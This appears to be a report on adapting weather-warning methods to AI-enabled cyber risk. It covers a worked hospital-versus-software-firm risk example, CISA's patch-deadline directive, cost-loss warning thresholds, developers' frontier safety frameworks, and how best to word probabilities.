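A severe flood that forecasters consider "possible but not expected" still gets a yellow warning, while minimal flooding gets none even when it is almost certain. One reason is the expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If a severe flood would cost a town £50 million and has a 3% chance of happening, the expected loss is £1.5 million. A 60% chance of minor flooding that would cost £500,000 has an expected loss of £300,000, a fifth as much. The other reason is that emergency planners need early notice, so the Flood Forecasting Centre often gives a yellow warning for very unlikely but severe floods many days ahead.

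The drawback is that one colour can describe very different situations. An amber weather warning may mean either that moderate disruption is very likely or that a disaster is unlikely but possible. Taylor (2023) points out in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* that news media and the Met Office's app typically show the public only the colour. The Flood Forecasting Centre tells its users to look at the combination of likelihood and impact, because each combination might call for a different response. A hospital expecting a few infected laptops needs its normal IT support, but one facing a small chance of weeks without computers needs to practise working on paper.

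The centre also bases its statement on a reasonable worst case, so floods will often be less severe than forecast. That is a sensible basis for planning, as long as readers know. If forecasters based an AI alert on a worst case without telling readers, the alert would look exaggerated in most years, even if the forecasters had judged the risk correctly.

### What makes it hard

Potter, Harrison and Kreft (2021) interviewed staff of weather, flood and emergency management agencies for *The benefits and challenges of implementing impact-based severe weather warning systems*. The interviewees saw benefits, such as better public understanding and possibly fewer false alarms. They also expected problems with missing data on impacts, unclear responsibility and the cost of the extra work.

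Missing data is probably the worst of these for cyber security. Anyone can count the roads closed by a flood, but the victim of a break-in may keep quiet about it. An agency also rarely knows what each hospital runs on its network. It could collect that information, but unlike a weather service's map of flood plains, a central list of hospitals with old remote-access systems would be very useful to an attacker, so the agency would have to protect the list as carefully as the hospitals themselves.

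It is unclear who should work out which organisations would be hurt, because no single body knows enough. A cyber agency understands the attackers, a health ministry knows which hospitals can take each other's patients, and a hospital's own staff know which machines they can't do without. For weather warnings, Fleming and colleagues recommend formal partnerships for this reason, and accept that in many countries the civil protection agency, not the weather service, will forecast impacts on particular places. Britain set up its Natural Hazards Partnership in 2011 to coordinate this work between public bodies.

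Some of the work falls on organisations that get little in return. Interviewees worried about the burden on agencies that would have to supply information to the forecasters. A hospital's IT team would likewise object if it filled in a long survey of its systems and received only the general alert sent to everyone.

The interviewees also raised the difficulty of deciding whether a warning should serve individuals or society as a whole. A risk that looks small to one hospital can be large for a national health service.

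### The hospital and the software firm

The hospital in this example has an old remote-access system that lets staff log in from home. Anyone on the internet can reach its login page, and the hospital is slow to install updates. The software firm installs security updates automatically and has little open to the internet. All the figures are illustrative.

The WMO guidelines describe risk as a combination of hazard, susceptibility and exposure, each of which varies with place and time, but they give no arithmetic for combining them. For a single kind of attack, the forecaster can multiply three probabilities:

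P(harm) = P(attackers have the capability) × P(they target this organisation, if they have it) × P(the attack succeeds, if they try)

| | Hospital | Software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups have the capability by early December 2027 | 60% | 60% |
| If so, at least one group targets the organisation within a year of getting it | 25% | 25% |
| If so, the attack succeeds | One third | 4% |
| All three happen | 5% | 0.6% |

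The second and third probabilities must assume that the earlier events have happened. If the forecaster used the chance of a successful attack by today's criminals in the last step, she would be mixing two kinds of attacker. The one third covers a whole campaign, with repeated attempts, against a particular network with real staff and defences, so it is not the same as AISI's 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview.

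The 5% leaves out attacks that don't depend on such an agent. Ordinary criminals can already get into the hospital through its old system, so its total risk is higher than 5%.

#### The least certain number

The chance of being targeted is the least known of the three. The forecaster can watch for new open-weight models and revise the 60% estimate, and the hospital can pay a security company to attack its network and refine the one-third estimate. But neither can test which victims criminals will choose. Past attacks are only a partial guide, because an AI agent that works alone for a few dollars a run lets a group attack many more organisations than it could by hand.

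If the chance of being targeted were 10%, the hospital's risk would be 2%, and if it were 50%, the risk would be 10%. The comparison between the two organisations is more dependable than either figure, because the hospital is about eight times as likely to suffer a successful attack whatever the chance of being targeted, as long as that chance is the same for both. An agency could therefore be fairly confident about who should act first even if it were unsure how likely an attack is.

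The assumption that both organisations have a 25% chance of being targeted is doubtful, since attackers often search the internet for systems they know how to break into. If the hospital's old system raised its chance to 40% and the firm's chance was only 10%, the results would be 8% and 0.24%, a 33-fold difference. The simple calculation probably understates the difference between the two.

#### One hospital or two hundred

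Suppose 200 hospitals have the same remote-access system and the same 5% risk. On average, 10 of them would lose control of their networks. But the 60% chance that some criminal groups get the capability applies to all the hospitals at once. If no group gets it, a 40% chance, no hospital suffers this kind of attack. If some do, about 17 hospitals suffer one (200 × 0.25 × ⅓), so a health ministry that planned for 10 would have planned for either too many or too few.

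The attacks may also come close together, because a group that has learned to break one such system can use the same method on the rest. A hospital whose computers fail can usually send patients to nearby hospitals, but not if their computers have failed too. The ministry's risk is therefore better described as a 60% chance of a national emergency than as a 5% chance of a local one.

#### How bad it would be

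If attackers took over the hospital's network, staff could lose access to patient records, test results and the booking system. They would postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere, and some patients could be seriously harmed. That would count as severe on the flood grid.

The Met Office's impact tables leave out secondary effects such as staff absence and difficulty in delivering health care. These are the main harm from a cyber attack on a hospital, so anyone adapting the tables would have to add them. The Met Office does consider the time of year, the time of day and local events, which also matter for cyber attacks. An attack during a winter flu outbreak would do more damage than the same attack in June, and an attacker can choose to strike on a holiday weekend.

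The software firm would lose some days of work and perhaps some customers. The loss could be far greater if the attackers reached the system it uses to send updates, because they could then put malicious code on its customers' machines. If the hospital were one of those customers, part of the firm's 0.6% would also count towards the hospital's risk.

On the flood grid, the hospital would be yellow if a 5% chance counts as very low and amber if it counts as low. The firm would be green for a minor impact and yellow for a significant one. Both could therefore be yellow, even though the probabilities differ eightfold and the stakes also differ. The colour is useful for getting attention, but the hospital's managers would learn more from the three numbers behind it, including what they can change. They have no control over the first number and little over the second. If they cut the chance of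 a successful attack from one third to the firm's 4% by replacing the old system, their risk would fall from 5% to 0.6%.

### CISA's deadlines for fixing flaws

The closest counterpart in cyber security to the Met Office's grid is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued on 10 June 2026. It sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix software flaws, and the agencies must adopt these deadlines by 7 December. CISA issued the directive partly out of concern that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of an update and the first attacks on those who haven't installed it (*BOD 26-04*, 2026). Hospitals and software firms don't have to comply, but CISA encourages them to do something similar.

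*How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the four factors that the deadline depends on. Each factor has two possible answers.

- Asset exposure: whether people without a login, or whom the organisation has no reason to trust, can reach the machine over a public network such as the internet.
- KEV status: whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, CISA's list of flaws known to be used by attackers.
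- Exploit automation: whether attackers can reliably automate the first four steps of an attack, from finding targets to exploiting the flaw.
- Technical impact: whether the flaw gives an attacker total control of the software, or all the information on the system, as opposed to something more limited.

The four factors make 16 combinations, and secondary accounts can leave a reader unsure which of them carry the three-day deadline. For instance, the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) gives only the combination in which all four answers point to high risk, but CERT/CC's table shows five combinations with that deadline.

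| Exposed? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline if in the KEV catalogue | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic triage | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus forensic triage | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic triage | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
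| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

Forensic triage checks whether intruders have already got in. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the guidance for this check is that agencies should identify affected systems within two hours of a flaw being added to the catalogue. They then have to save evidence that would be lost when a machine is switched off, install the update, and produce a report within 72 hours.

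#### Two combinations worked through

Suppose researchers find a flaw in the hospital's remote-access system. Anyone on the internet can reach the system, attackers can automate the whole attack, and a successful attack gives them total control. CISA has not yet put the flaw in the catalogue. A federal agency in the hospital's position would have three days to fix it. If CISA then listed the flaw, the agency would also have to check for intruders.

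Taking the system off the internet would change the exposure answer from yes to no, which would extend the deadline for an unlisted flaw from 3 days to 60. A listed flaw would still have a 3-day deadline and require the check for intruders, because attackers who had already entered the network by another route could still reach the system.

Now suppose a server inside the software firm's network has a flaw. The server isn't exposed to the internet, and attackers would have to tailor each attack by hand, but a successful attack would give them total control. The flaw isn't in the catalogue, so under the directive the firm could leave it until the server's next major upgrade or rebuild. If the flaw were added, the firm would have 14 days to fix it.

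For the hospital, learning what can wait is as useful as learning what is urgent. A small IT team can't fix everything at once, and general advice to install all updates quickly doesn't help it choose what to fix first.

#### How far this is impact-based warning

The directive solves part of the problem of missing data by dividing the work. CISA publishes its answers on KEV status, automation and technical impact for every numbered flaw, and each agency works out which of its own machines outsiders can reach. CISA can therefore set the right deadline without a central list of everyone's systems. The same division would suit AI alerts well, since the sender knows about the hazard and the recipient knows about its own network.

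But the directive's "technical impact" measures control over software, not harm to people. If the four answers were the same, a flaw in the server that displays the hospital canteen's menu would have the same deadline as one in the server that holds blood test results. In WMO terms, the directive covers the hazard and exposure well but does little to assess how badly the organisation would be hurt. A hospital that borrowed the table could also ask whether patient care would stop if the machine failed, and use the answer to decide which of two urgent repairs to do first.

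AI may also make the automation factor less useful. An agent may be able to carry out an attack next year that needed a skilled person last year, which would make an old "no" wrong. Of the eight combinations in which attackers cannot automate the attack, six would get a shorter deadline or an extra check if that answer changed to yes. The deadline for the firm's internal server would move from the next major upgrade to 60 days. If the answer became yes for nearly every flaw, the factor would no longer help IT teams choose between flaws, and they would have far more urgent repairs.

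#### Where the deadlines fall short

Wiley calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will mistake them for a schedule every organisation should follow. Whether organisations can fix listed flaws this fast is separate from whether the method picks the right flaws. Three of the firm's other criticisms concern the method.

Attackers may use a flaw before CISA lists it. In the most dangerous case, an exposed, automatable flaw that gives total control, the directive sets a three-day deadline with or without a listing. If attackers can't automate the attack, an unlisted flaw in an exposed system has a 14-day deadline even when it gives total control, and the directive doesn't require a check for intruders. A criminal group already using the flaw therefore gets up to 11 more days than under the three-day deadline, and the victim is less likely to notice.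 AI-assisted searches for flaws could make such attacks more common, because attackers can find and use flaws that no defender has seen.

Other flaws have no update. Wiley notes that the guidance doesn't deal with these, and that CISA's FAQ treats an update as the normal remedy. An agency can take an exposed machine off the internet, which may lengthen the deadline, or ask CISA for help with a special case. A hospital may not be able to disconnect a system that doctors use at night, so it would need to plan, before such a flaw appeared, how they would work without it.

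The answers may also be wrong or hard to check. Wiley notes that information on automation and technical impact may be incomplete, and an organisation can rarely test either for itself. It can more easily check exposure, but only for machines it knows about. If the hospital's IT staff had forgotten that the old remote-access system was still running, they would not look it up in the table, and no deadline would apply to the machine most likely to let the attackers in.

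## Deciding whether and when to warn

The hospital's managers may consider a 5% chance of losing control of the network small, and they could spend money on nurses instead of on reducing that risk. Whether they should act depends on how much protection costs and how much harm it would prevent. Weather researchers have a simple rule for this decision, which an agency can also use to decide when a warning is worth sending.

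### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of protecting, L the loss if harm comes to an unprotected organisation, and p the probability of that harm. An organisation that buys perfect protection pays C whether or not the harm comes. One that does nothing loses pL on average. Protecting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C/L

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather forecasting system, credits this model to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied it to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by running to help, C is $60. If a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, L is $600. C/L is then 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, even though up to nine in ten of his shouts could be false alarms.

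Few cyber defences are perfect. If protection prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the organisation pays C and still loses p(1 − e)L on average. That total is lower than pL when

p > C/(eL)

Suppose the hospital could add a second login check to its remote-access system and pay a company to watch its network at night. The package costs £200,000 and would prevent half of a £10 million loss, so the threshold is 200,000 / (0.5 × 10,000,000), or 4%. To keep the comparison simple, the software firm has the same costs. These figures are illustrative, as are the risks of 5% and 0.6% worked out earlier for the two organisations.

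| | Hospital, 5% risk | Software firm, 0.6% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost without the package | £500,000 | £60,000 |
| Average cost with the package | £200,000 + £250,000 = £450,000 | £200,000 + £30,000 = £230,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Buy the package | Don't buy it |

Under the same rule, each should pay at most peL for this much protection, which is £250,000 for the hospital and £30,000 for the firm.

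The hospital's decision is close. Its risk exceeds the 4% threshold only if the chance that criminal groups get the capability is above 48%. The forecaster estimated that chance at about 60%, but her more cautious colleague's estimate of 37% would put the hospital's risk at 3.1%, and the managers would not buy the package. Two other considerations favour buying. The package would also stop some ordinary criminals, whom the 5% risk estimate leaves out, and counting another £5 million for harm to patients would lower the threshold to 2.7%.

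The rule also depends on whose losses count. If attackers used the software firm's update system to reach its customers, the total loss might be £100 million, most of it falling on other people. The threshold would then be 0.4%, and the firm's 0.6% would exceed it. A firm that counts only its own losses would therefore ignore a warning that an agency would be right to send.

### One threshold cannot suit every recipient

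A warning that only says to act now implies a probability threshold, even if nobody at the agency has worked one out. Roulston and Smith point out that forecasters who leave out the probability are making an unstated assumption about their users' cost-loss ratios. A 4% threshold suits the hospital but is too low for any organisation that would have to shut down a production line to protect itself.

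An agency could publish the probability and let recipients decide. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a 10% chance of rain, where only users with a cost-loss ratio below 10% act on the forecast. Roulston and Smith favour this approach because it keeps forecasting separate from deciding. It works less well for cyber attacks, because the hospital given the agency's 60% would still have to estimate its chance of being a target, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the cost and effect of each defence. Few small IT teams have ever done that. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, describes how users of weather forecasts can correct for a forecaster who is usually too gloomy by choosing a threshold based on past performance. AI forecasts have no such record, so recipients would have to use the 60% uncorrected.

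Graded warnings require less of the organisations that receive them. An agency could use a lower grade to recommend cheap precautions and a higher one to recommend major spending, and each organisation would respond to the grade that fits its costs. Or the agency could sort the recipients itself and warn hospitals with old remote-access systems separately from firms that update automatically, much as CISA sorts software flaws in its directive.

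Sorting is probably the most useful of these for a hospital, because the agency does the difficult part once for everybody. With almost no extra work, the agency can also publish the probability for banks and large companies that have their own analysts.

### False alarms and misses

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose an agency has estimated the risk of a successful attack for each of 1,000 organisations that have the same costs as the hospital. It puts 600 of them at 1%, 300 at 5%, 80 at 20% and 20 at 50%. If its forecasts are calibrated and none of the organisations has extra protection, attackers would succeed against about 47 of them: 6, 15, 16 and 10 from the four groups.

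CAWCR calculates the cost of a warning policy by adding C for every hit or false alarm and L for every miss. Because the hospital's package prevents only half the loss, each hit here costs £5 million on top of C.

| Warn at or above | Warnings | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Total cost, package at £200,000 | Total cost, package at £1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 47 | 953 | 0 | £435m | £1,735m |
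| 5% | 400 | 41 | 359 | 6 | £345m | £865m |
| 20% | 100 | 26 | 74 | 21 | £360m | £490m |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 37 | £424m | £450m |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47 | £470m | £470m |

With the cheaper package, the best policy is to warn at 5%, which is consistent with the 4% threshold. Nine in ten of those warnings are false alarms, even though the agency has made no mistake. With the more expensive package, the threshold is 30%, and the best policy is to warn only the 20 organisations most at risk and accept 37 misses.

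Critics tend to judge an agency by whichever column looks worst. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* describes villagers who hear "5%", see no wolf and decide that the boy was wrong. An agency that raised its threshold from 5% to 50% in response to such complaints would cut its false alarms from 359 to 10, but the organisations would be £79 million worse off.

### Recipients who tolerate few false alarms

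The table assumes that every organisation does what the agency advises. Roulston and Smith dropped that assumption. In their model, a fraction q of recipients comply with a warning, so the average cost when the forecaster warns is

qC + (1 − q)pL

If q never changes, the best threshold is still C/L. But the villagers in the fable stopped coming after a few false alarms, so Roulston and Smith let compliance depend on the threshold t at which the forecaster warns:

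q = t^λ

The exponent λ measures the strength of the cry-wolf effect. At λ = 0 everyone always complies. The larger λ is, the faster compliance falls as the forecaster lowers the threshold.

They first worked through a simple case in which λ is 1 and the forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The best threshold for a user with cost-loss ratio c is then

t = (2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3)) / 3

When protection costs very little compared with the loss, c is close to zero and t is about 1/√3, or 58%. Under the ordinary rule, the forecaster would warn at almost any probability. Roulston and Smith noted that the Met Office was then using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high unless frequent false alarms lead many people to ignore warnings.

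Applying their formula for compliance to the 1,000 organisations shows how the best threshold moves. The figures are savings compared with never warning, using the £200,000 package.

| Warn at or above | Everyone complies (λ = 0) | Mild cry-wolf effect (λ = 0.2) | Strong cry-wolf effect (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £35m | £14m | £0.4m |
| 5% | £125m | £69m | £6m |
| 20% | £110m | £80m | £22m |
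| 50% | £46m | £40m | £23m |

With a mild effect, the agency does best with a warning threshold of 20%. It doesn't warn the 300 organisations at 5%, including our hospital, so that those at greater risk will listen. With a strong effect, warnings save less than a fifth of what they could have, whatever the threshold.

Roulston and Smith's findings don't justify high thresholds for AI alerts. They found that raising the threshold helped most when confident forecasts were fairly common and users were only moderately intolerant of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, raising it to about 30% cut costs by more than half in the best case. When confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant, raising the threshold cut costs by less than 5%. Forecasts that a particular hospital will probably lose its network are very rare, so an agency that waited for them would hardly ever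 warn anyone.

The size of λ is also unknown. Roulston and Smith called the relation between false alarms and compliance poorly understood, and they expected people to watch what their neighbours do, which would make compliance harder to predict. Compliance also need not depend only on the threshold. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, advises agencies to explain why a false alarm happened, since people who understand the reason usually respond as before. If that holds for hospitals, an agency can reduce λ by explaining its false alarms, and does not have to leave the hospital at 5% without a warning.

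### How long an agency can afford to wait

An agency that waits will know more, but its recipients will have less time. How much time they need depends on the defence.

If AISI's estimate of the lag is right, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra in spring 2027. In this example, the hospital wants to be ready by mid-April. The times, costs and effects below are illustrative, and each row shows them for a hospital that takes only that step.

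| Step | Time needed | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Threshold | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close internet ports that nobody needs | 2 days | £1,000 | 5% | 0.2% | 13 April 2027 |
| Add the login check and night-time monitoring | 6 weeks | £200,000 | 50% | 4% | Early March 2027 |
| Replace the remote-access system | 9 months | £400,000 | 88% | 4.5% | Mid-July 2026 |

The hospital should have begun replacing its system in July, four months before AISI ran the test that showed what GPT-6.2 Astra could do. An agency advising it to start then would have had to rely on the trend, which was weaker evidence than the test result but was available in time. The Five Eyes statement of 22 June came about three weeks before the hospital should have started, though it did not single out hospitals.

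Early access can also give defenders too little time to act. Google gave vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model about two weeks before general release, and the model found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Two weeks may be enough to write and install an update, but it is too short for a hospital that needs a new system.

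Closing unused ports has such a low threshold that both the hospital and the software firm should do it. It is also easy to reverse, since a technician who closes the wrong port can reopen it the same afternoon. An agency can therefore recommend steps like this to everyone on thin evidence, and save more expensive measures for organisations at higher risk or for when it knows more. This partly solves the problem of choosing one threshold, because a single early warning can contain advice with different thresholds.

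#### What waiting is worth

Waiting is only worthwhile if the new evidence could change the decision. Suppose the hospital considers delaying the £200,000 package until April, and there is an even chance that an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra appears before then. If one does, the forecast for criminal groups rises from 59% (which the forecaster rounded to "about 60%") to 72%, and the hospital's risk rises to 6%. If none does, the forecast falls to about 46%, because the two equally likely outcomes must average 59%, and the hospital's risk falls to 3.8%.

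At 3.8% the hospital would not buy the package. It would save £200,000 and give up protection worth about £192,000, a gain of about £8,000. There is a 50% chance of this, so waiting is worth about £4,000. If a tenth of the hospital's total risk falls within the months of delay, going without the package for that time costs about £25,000. That is more than waiting is worth, so the hospital should buy now.

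For the £400,000 replacement, the same calculation gives about £31,000 for waiting and £44,000 for starting at once. Waiting looks better as a defence becomes more expensive, because the hospital would lose more if it turned out not to need it.

#### The case for a later warning

An early warning takes up staff time even if organisations buy nothing in response. If 10,000 organisations each spend half a day on an alert, and staff cost £300 a day, the alert costs them £1.5 million in total. The Australian Signals Directorate alone has been issuing about 12 alerts a day. A hospital that spends time on a vague alert may have none left for a more precise one later.

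Early warnings are also more likely to get important details wrong. An agency warned to expect attacks on one make of firewall may send technicians to the wrong machines. It may also lose some trust in the warnings when a predicted danger is slow to appear.

These are good reasons to keep early warnings few and short, but weaker reasons to give no warning, because forecasts of AI cyber capability have so far mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. An agency that had waited in 2026 for better evidence would usually have learned that it had less time than it thought. Waiting makes most sense for specific advice, such as which product to disconnect, where a few more days of investigation can prevent an expensive mistake and the recipient needs only a day or two to act.

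### Thresholds that developers set in advance

Agencies can avoid some of the argument over timing by deciding beforehand what evidence would make them warn. AI developers already do something like this with their own models. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (3.1, 17 April 2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets a lower alert threshold for each level and runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model has come.

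The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer. Google tests a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, and tests later versions if they have become meaningfully more capable. A model could therefore pass a critical level between tests, so the alert threshold should be low enough to flag that possibility in advance. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or change the threshold. The first version of the framework, from May 2024, gave specific testing intervals. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* records the aim of testing after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning.

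When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how near it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to set off Google's early alert for cyber capabilities, and Gemini 3 Pro still met the alert threshold in November 2025, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the older test set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, and kept its safeguards in place. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro,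 the next model, which had stronger cyber skills.

That alert was public at least five months before the first of the 2026 government warnings, but nobody had designed it to reach a hospital. Google aims to inform governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", but passing the alert threshold is not enough on its own. Once several models in a row have passed the threshold, the alert also gives outsiders little idea of how fast the danger is growing, and the challenge scores become more useful.

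#### How vague the thresholds are

Google sets its critical level for cyber at the point where a model provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift is the extra ability a model gives an attacker. The published definition has no figure for "sufficient" or "severe", so two careful readers could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has reached the level.

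Other developers' documents have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which left them free to decide later what to do.

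Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the risk they will accept as a probability and a severity. These are the p and L of the cost-loss rule, and without them an outsider can't work out whether a company's threshold is too high. The study scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some low scores reflect a young field, but they found that a company adopting its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so inexperience explains only part of the problem. A review of Google's current framework, which came out after their study, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged it an improvement but found that it still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

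Developers have some reason to avoid exact thresholds. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes cyber thresholds as challenging to set and evaluate. An exact score can also become useless within months, once models solve every task in the test. When Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as though the model had. This is sensible whenever missing a dangerous capability would do far more harm than a false alarm.

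A more serious difficulty for warnings is that Google also considers what other public models can do. If a competitor's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may judge that its own release adds little risk. That may be reasonable for a release decision, but the hospital faces the combined risk from all models. If an agency relied on developers' release decisions, each developer could report that its own model made little difference while the total risk kept rising.

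An agency could agree on a more definite trigger with developers and testers. For example, a developer might have to notify it within a week if a model completed a hardened range in at least 3 of 10 runs. The threshold matters because results vary by chance. With a threshold of three, the agency would hear about a model with a true success rate of 30% only 62% of the time. If one success were enough, it would hear about that model 97% of the time, but also about 40% of models with a true rate of only 5%. One success is the better trigger because a notice to an agency is much less disruptive than a public warning, and the agency can ask for more runs before it writes to any hospitals.

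## Saying how likely it is and how sure you are

An agency that has decided to warn the hospital still has to choose how to word its forecast. It could describe the forecaster's 60% as "likely", "a real possibility" or "only a matter of time", and the hospital's managers would understand each differently. Psychologists have tested many such wordings, mostly with weather and climate forecasts. They usually favour giving readers numbers, but numbers can backfire when the disaster is unlikely, as it is in many AI warnings.

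### Probability, severity and confidence

A warning can describe how likely an event is (its probability), how bad it would be (its severity) and how good the evidence is (the forecaster's confidence). "A serious threat" could mean any of these. For the hospital, the probability of losing control of its network is 5%. The severity is high, because some patients could be seriously harmed. Confidence is low, because nobody knows how likely criminals are to choose this hospital, and its risk could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

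If the agency folds confidence into probability, for instance by writing "possible" instead of "likely" because the evidence is thin, the reader can't tell whether it has good evidence of a small chance or poor evidence of a large one. If 5% is the forecaster's average over everything she thinks plausible, the cost-loss rule gives the same answer however unsure she is. But when confidence is low, the managers should expect the figure to change, prefer steps they can reverse, and consider paying for better evidence, such as a test attack on their own network.

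Readers confuse these things even when a warning states them separately. In August 2019, Taylor showed wind warnings to 550 people in London and in Yorkshire and the Humber. Some saw only a colour, some also saw text saying how likely and how severe the effects would be, and the rest saw that text and the Met Office's grid. These are the average ratings from people who saw the colour and the text.

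| Rating | Amber: likely, moderate impact | Amber: unlikely, high impact | Red: likely, high impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (0–100) | 55.7 | 52.3 | 74.8 |
| Concern (0–100) | 51.4 | 46.4 | 71.2 |
| Trust in the forecast (0–100) | 62.6 | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Intention to act (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Readers rated the unlikely event as less severe, although they had read that it would have the higher impact of the two amber events. Learning that a severe event was unlikely also left them less worried than people who saw only the colour amber, who rated their concern at 53.9. Adding the grid raised concern to 54.4. The format made no clear difference to what people said they would do about the unlikely event.

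### The scale British intelligence analysts use

British intelligence analysts share a set of terms for probability called the PHIA yardstick, named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, uses it throughout.

| Term | Probability | What the NCSC applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI will keep making parts of a break-in more effective and efficient |
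| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI tools will give more states and other groups the means to break in |
| Likely | 55–75% | The release of capable open-source models makes it easier to build similar ones |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Somebody develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 |
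| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Nothing |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |

The gaps between the ranges keep neighbouring terms distinct, but estimates that fall in a gap have no term. The forecaster's 60% is "likely" and her worried colleague's 80% is "highly likely", but the cautious colleague's 37% falls between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility".

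A shared scale is better than letting each analyst choose an adverb, but it can't make a vague event precise. Five of the NCSC's six key judgements contain "almost certainly", and most of them would be hard to get wrong. The first judgement in the table would be correct whether AI made break-ins 2% more efficient or ten times more efficient.

The judgement on automated attacks was much more useful, because it could turn out wrong. The NCSC thought that skilled people would still be needed in advanced attacks until 2027. Within a year, Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network on its own in some of its attempts, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened one in every attempt. The tests had no active defenders, and the NCSC's "unlikely" allows a chance of about one in three, so the judgement was not simply wrong. But an organisation that relied on it in 2025 would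 have prepared for a slower threat than the one it now faces.

A confidence rating might have helped. The NCSC said that AI was changing fast and that technical surprise was likely, but it didn't give individual judgements confidence ratings. Readers therefore couldn't see that the forecast about automation, which depended on how fast the models would improve, was less certain than the forecast that criminals would use more AI.

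### How readers take the words

The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, uses a similar scale in its reports. David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public in 24 countries understood it and found that people took its terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. If the same happens with the British scale, readers will take "almost certain" to mean something less likely than intended, and "remote chance" something more likely.

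They tested a remedy, putting the numbers next to the words. According to Fordham University, this doubled the rate of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms, and it worked in every country tested. A table of definitions elsewhere in the document is a poor substitute, since American readers in an earlier experiment by Budescu and colleagues misjudged the terms even when they had the definitions. The NCSC shows its ranges once, near the top of the page, so they are missing whenever a newspaper or another agency quotes a single sentence. Writing "highly likely (80–90%)" each time would take almost no effort.

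### Whether numbers improve decisions

Understanding a probability is only useful if it leads to better choices. LeClerc, working with the psychologist Susan Joslyn, used a game to test whether it does in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). Students played the manager of a road maintenance company through 120 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more (a cost-loss ratio of one sixth).

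All the students saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, some as a number of "days like this" out of 100, and others got a computer's advice on whether to salt. The advice followed the 17% rule exactly, so a student who always obeyed it would have made the best possible decisions. The results below are for the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first.

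| Forecast | Average loss per night compared with the best decisions | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 |

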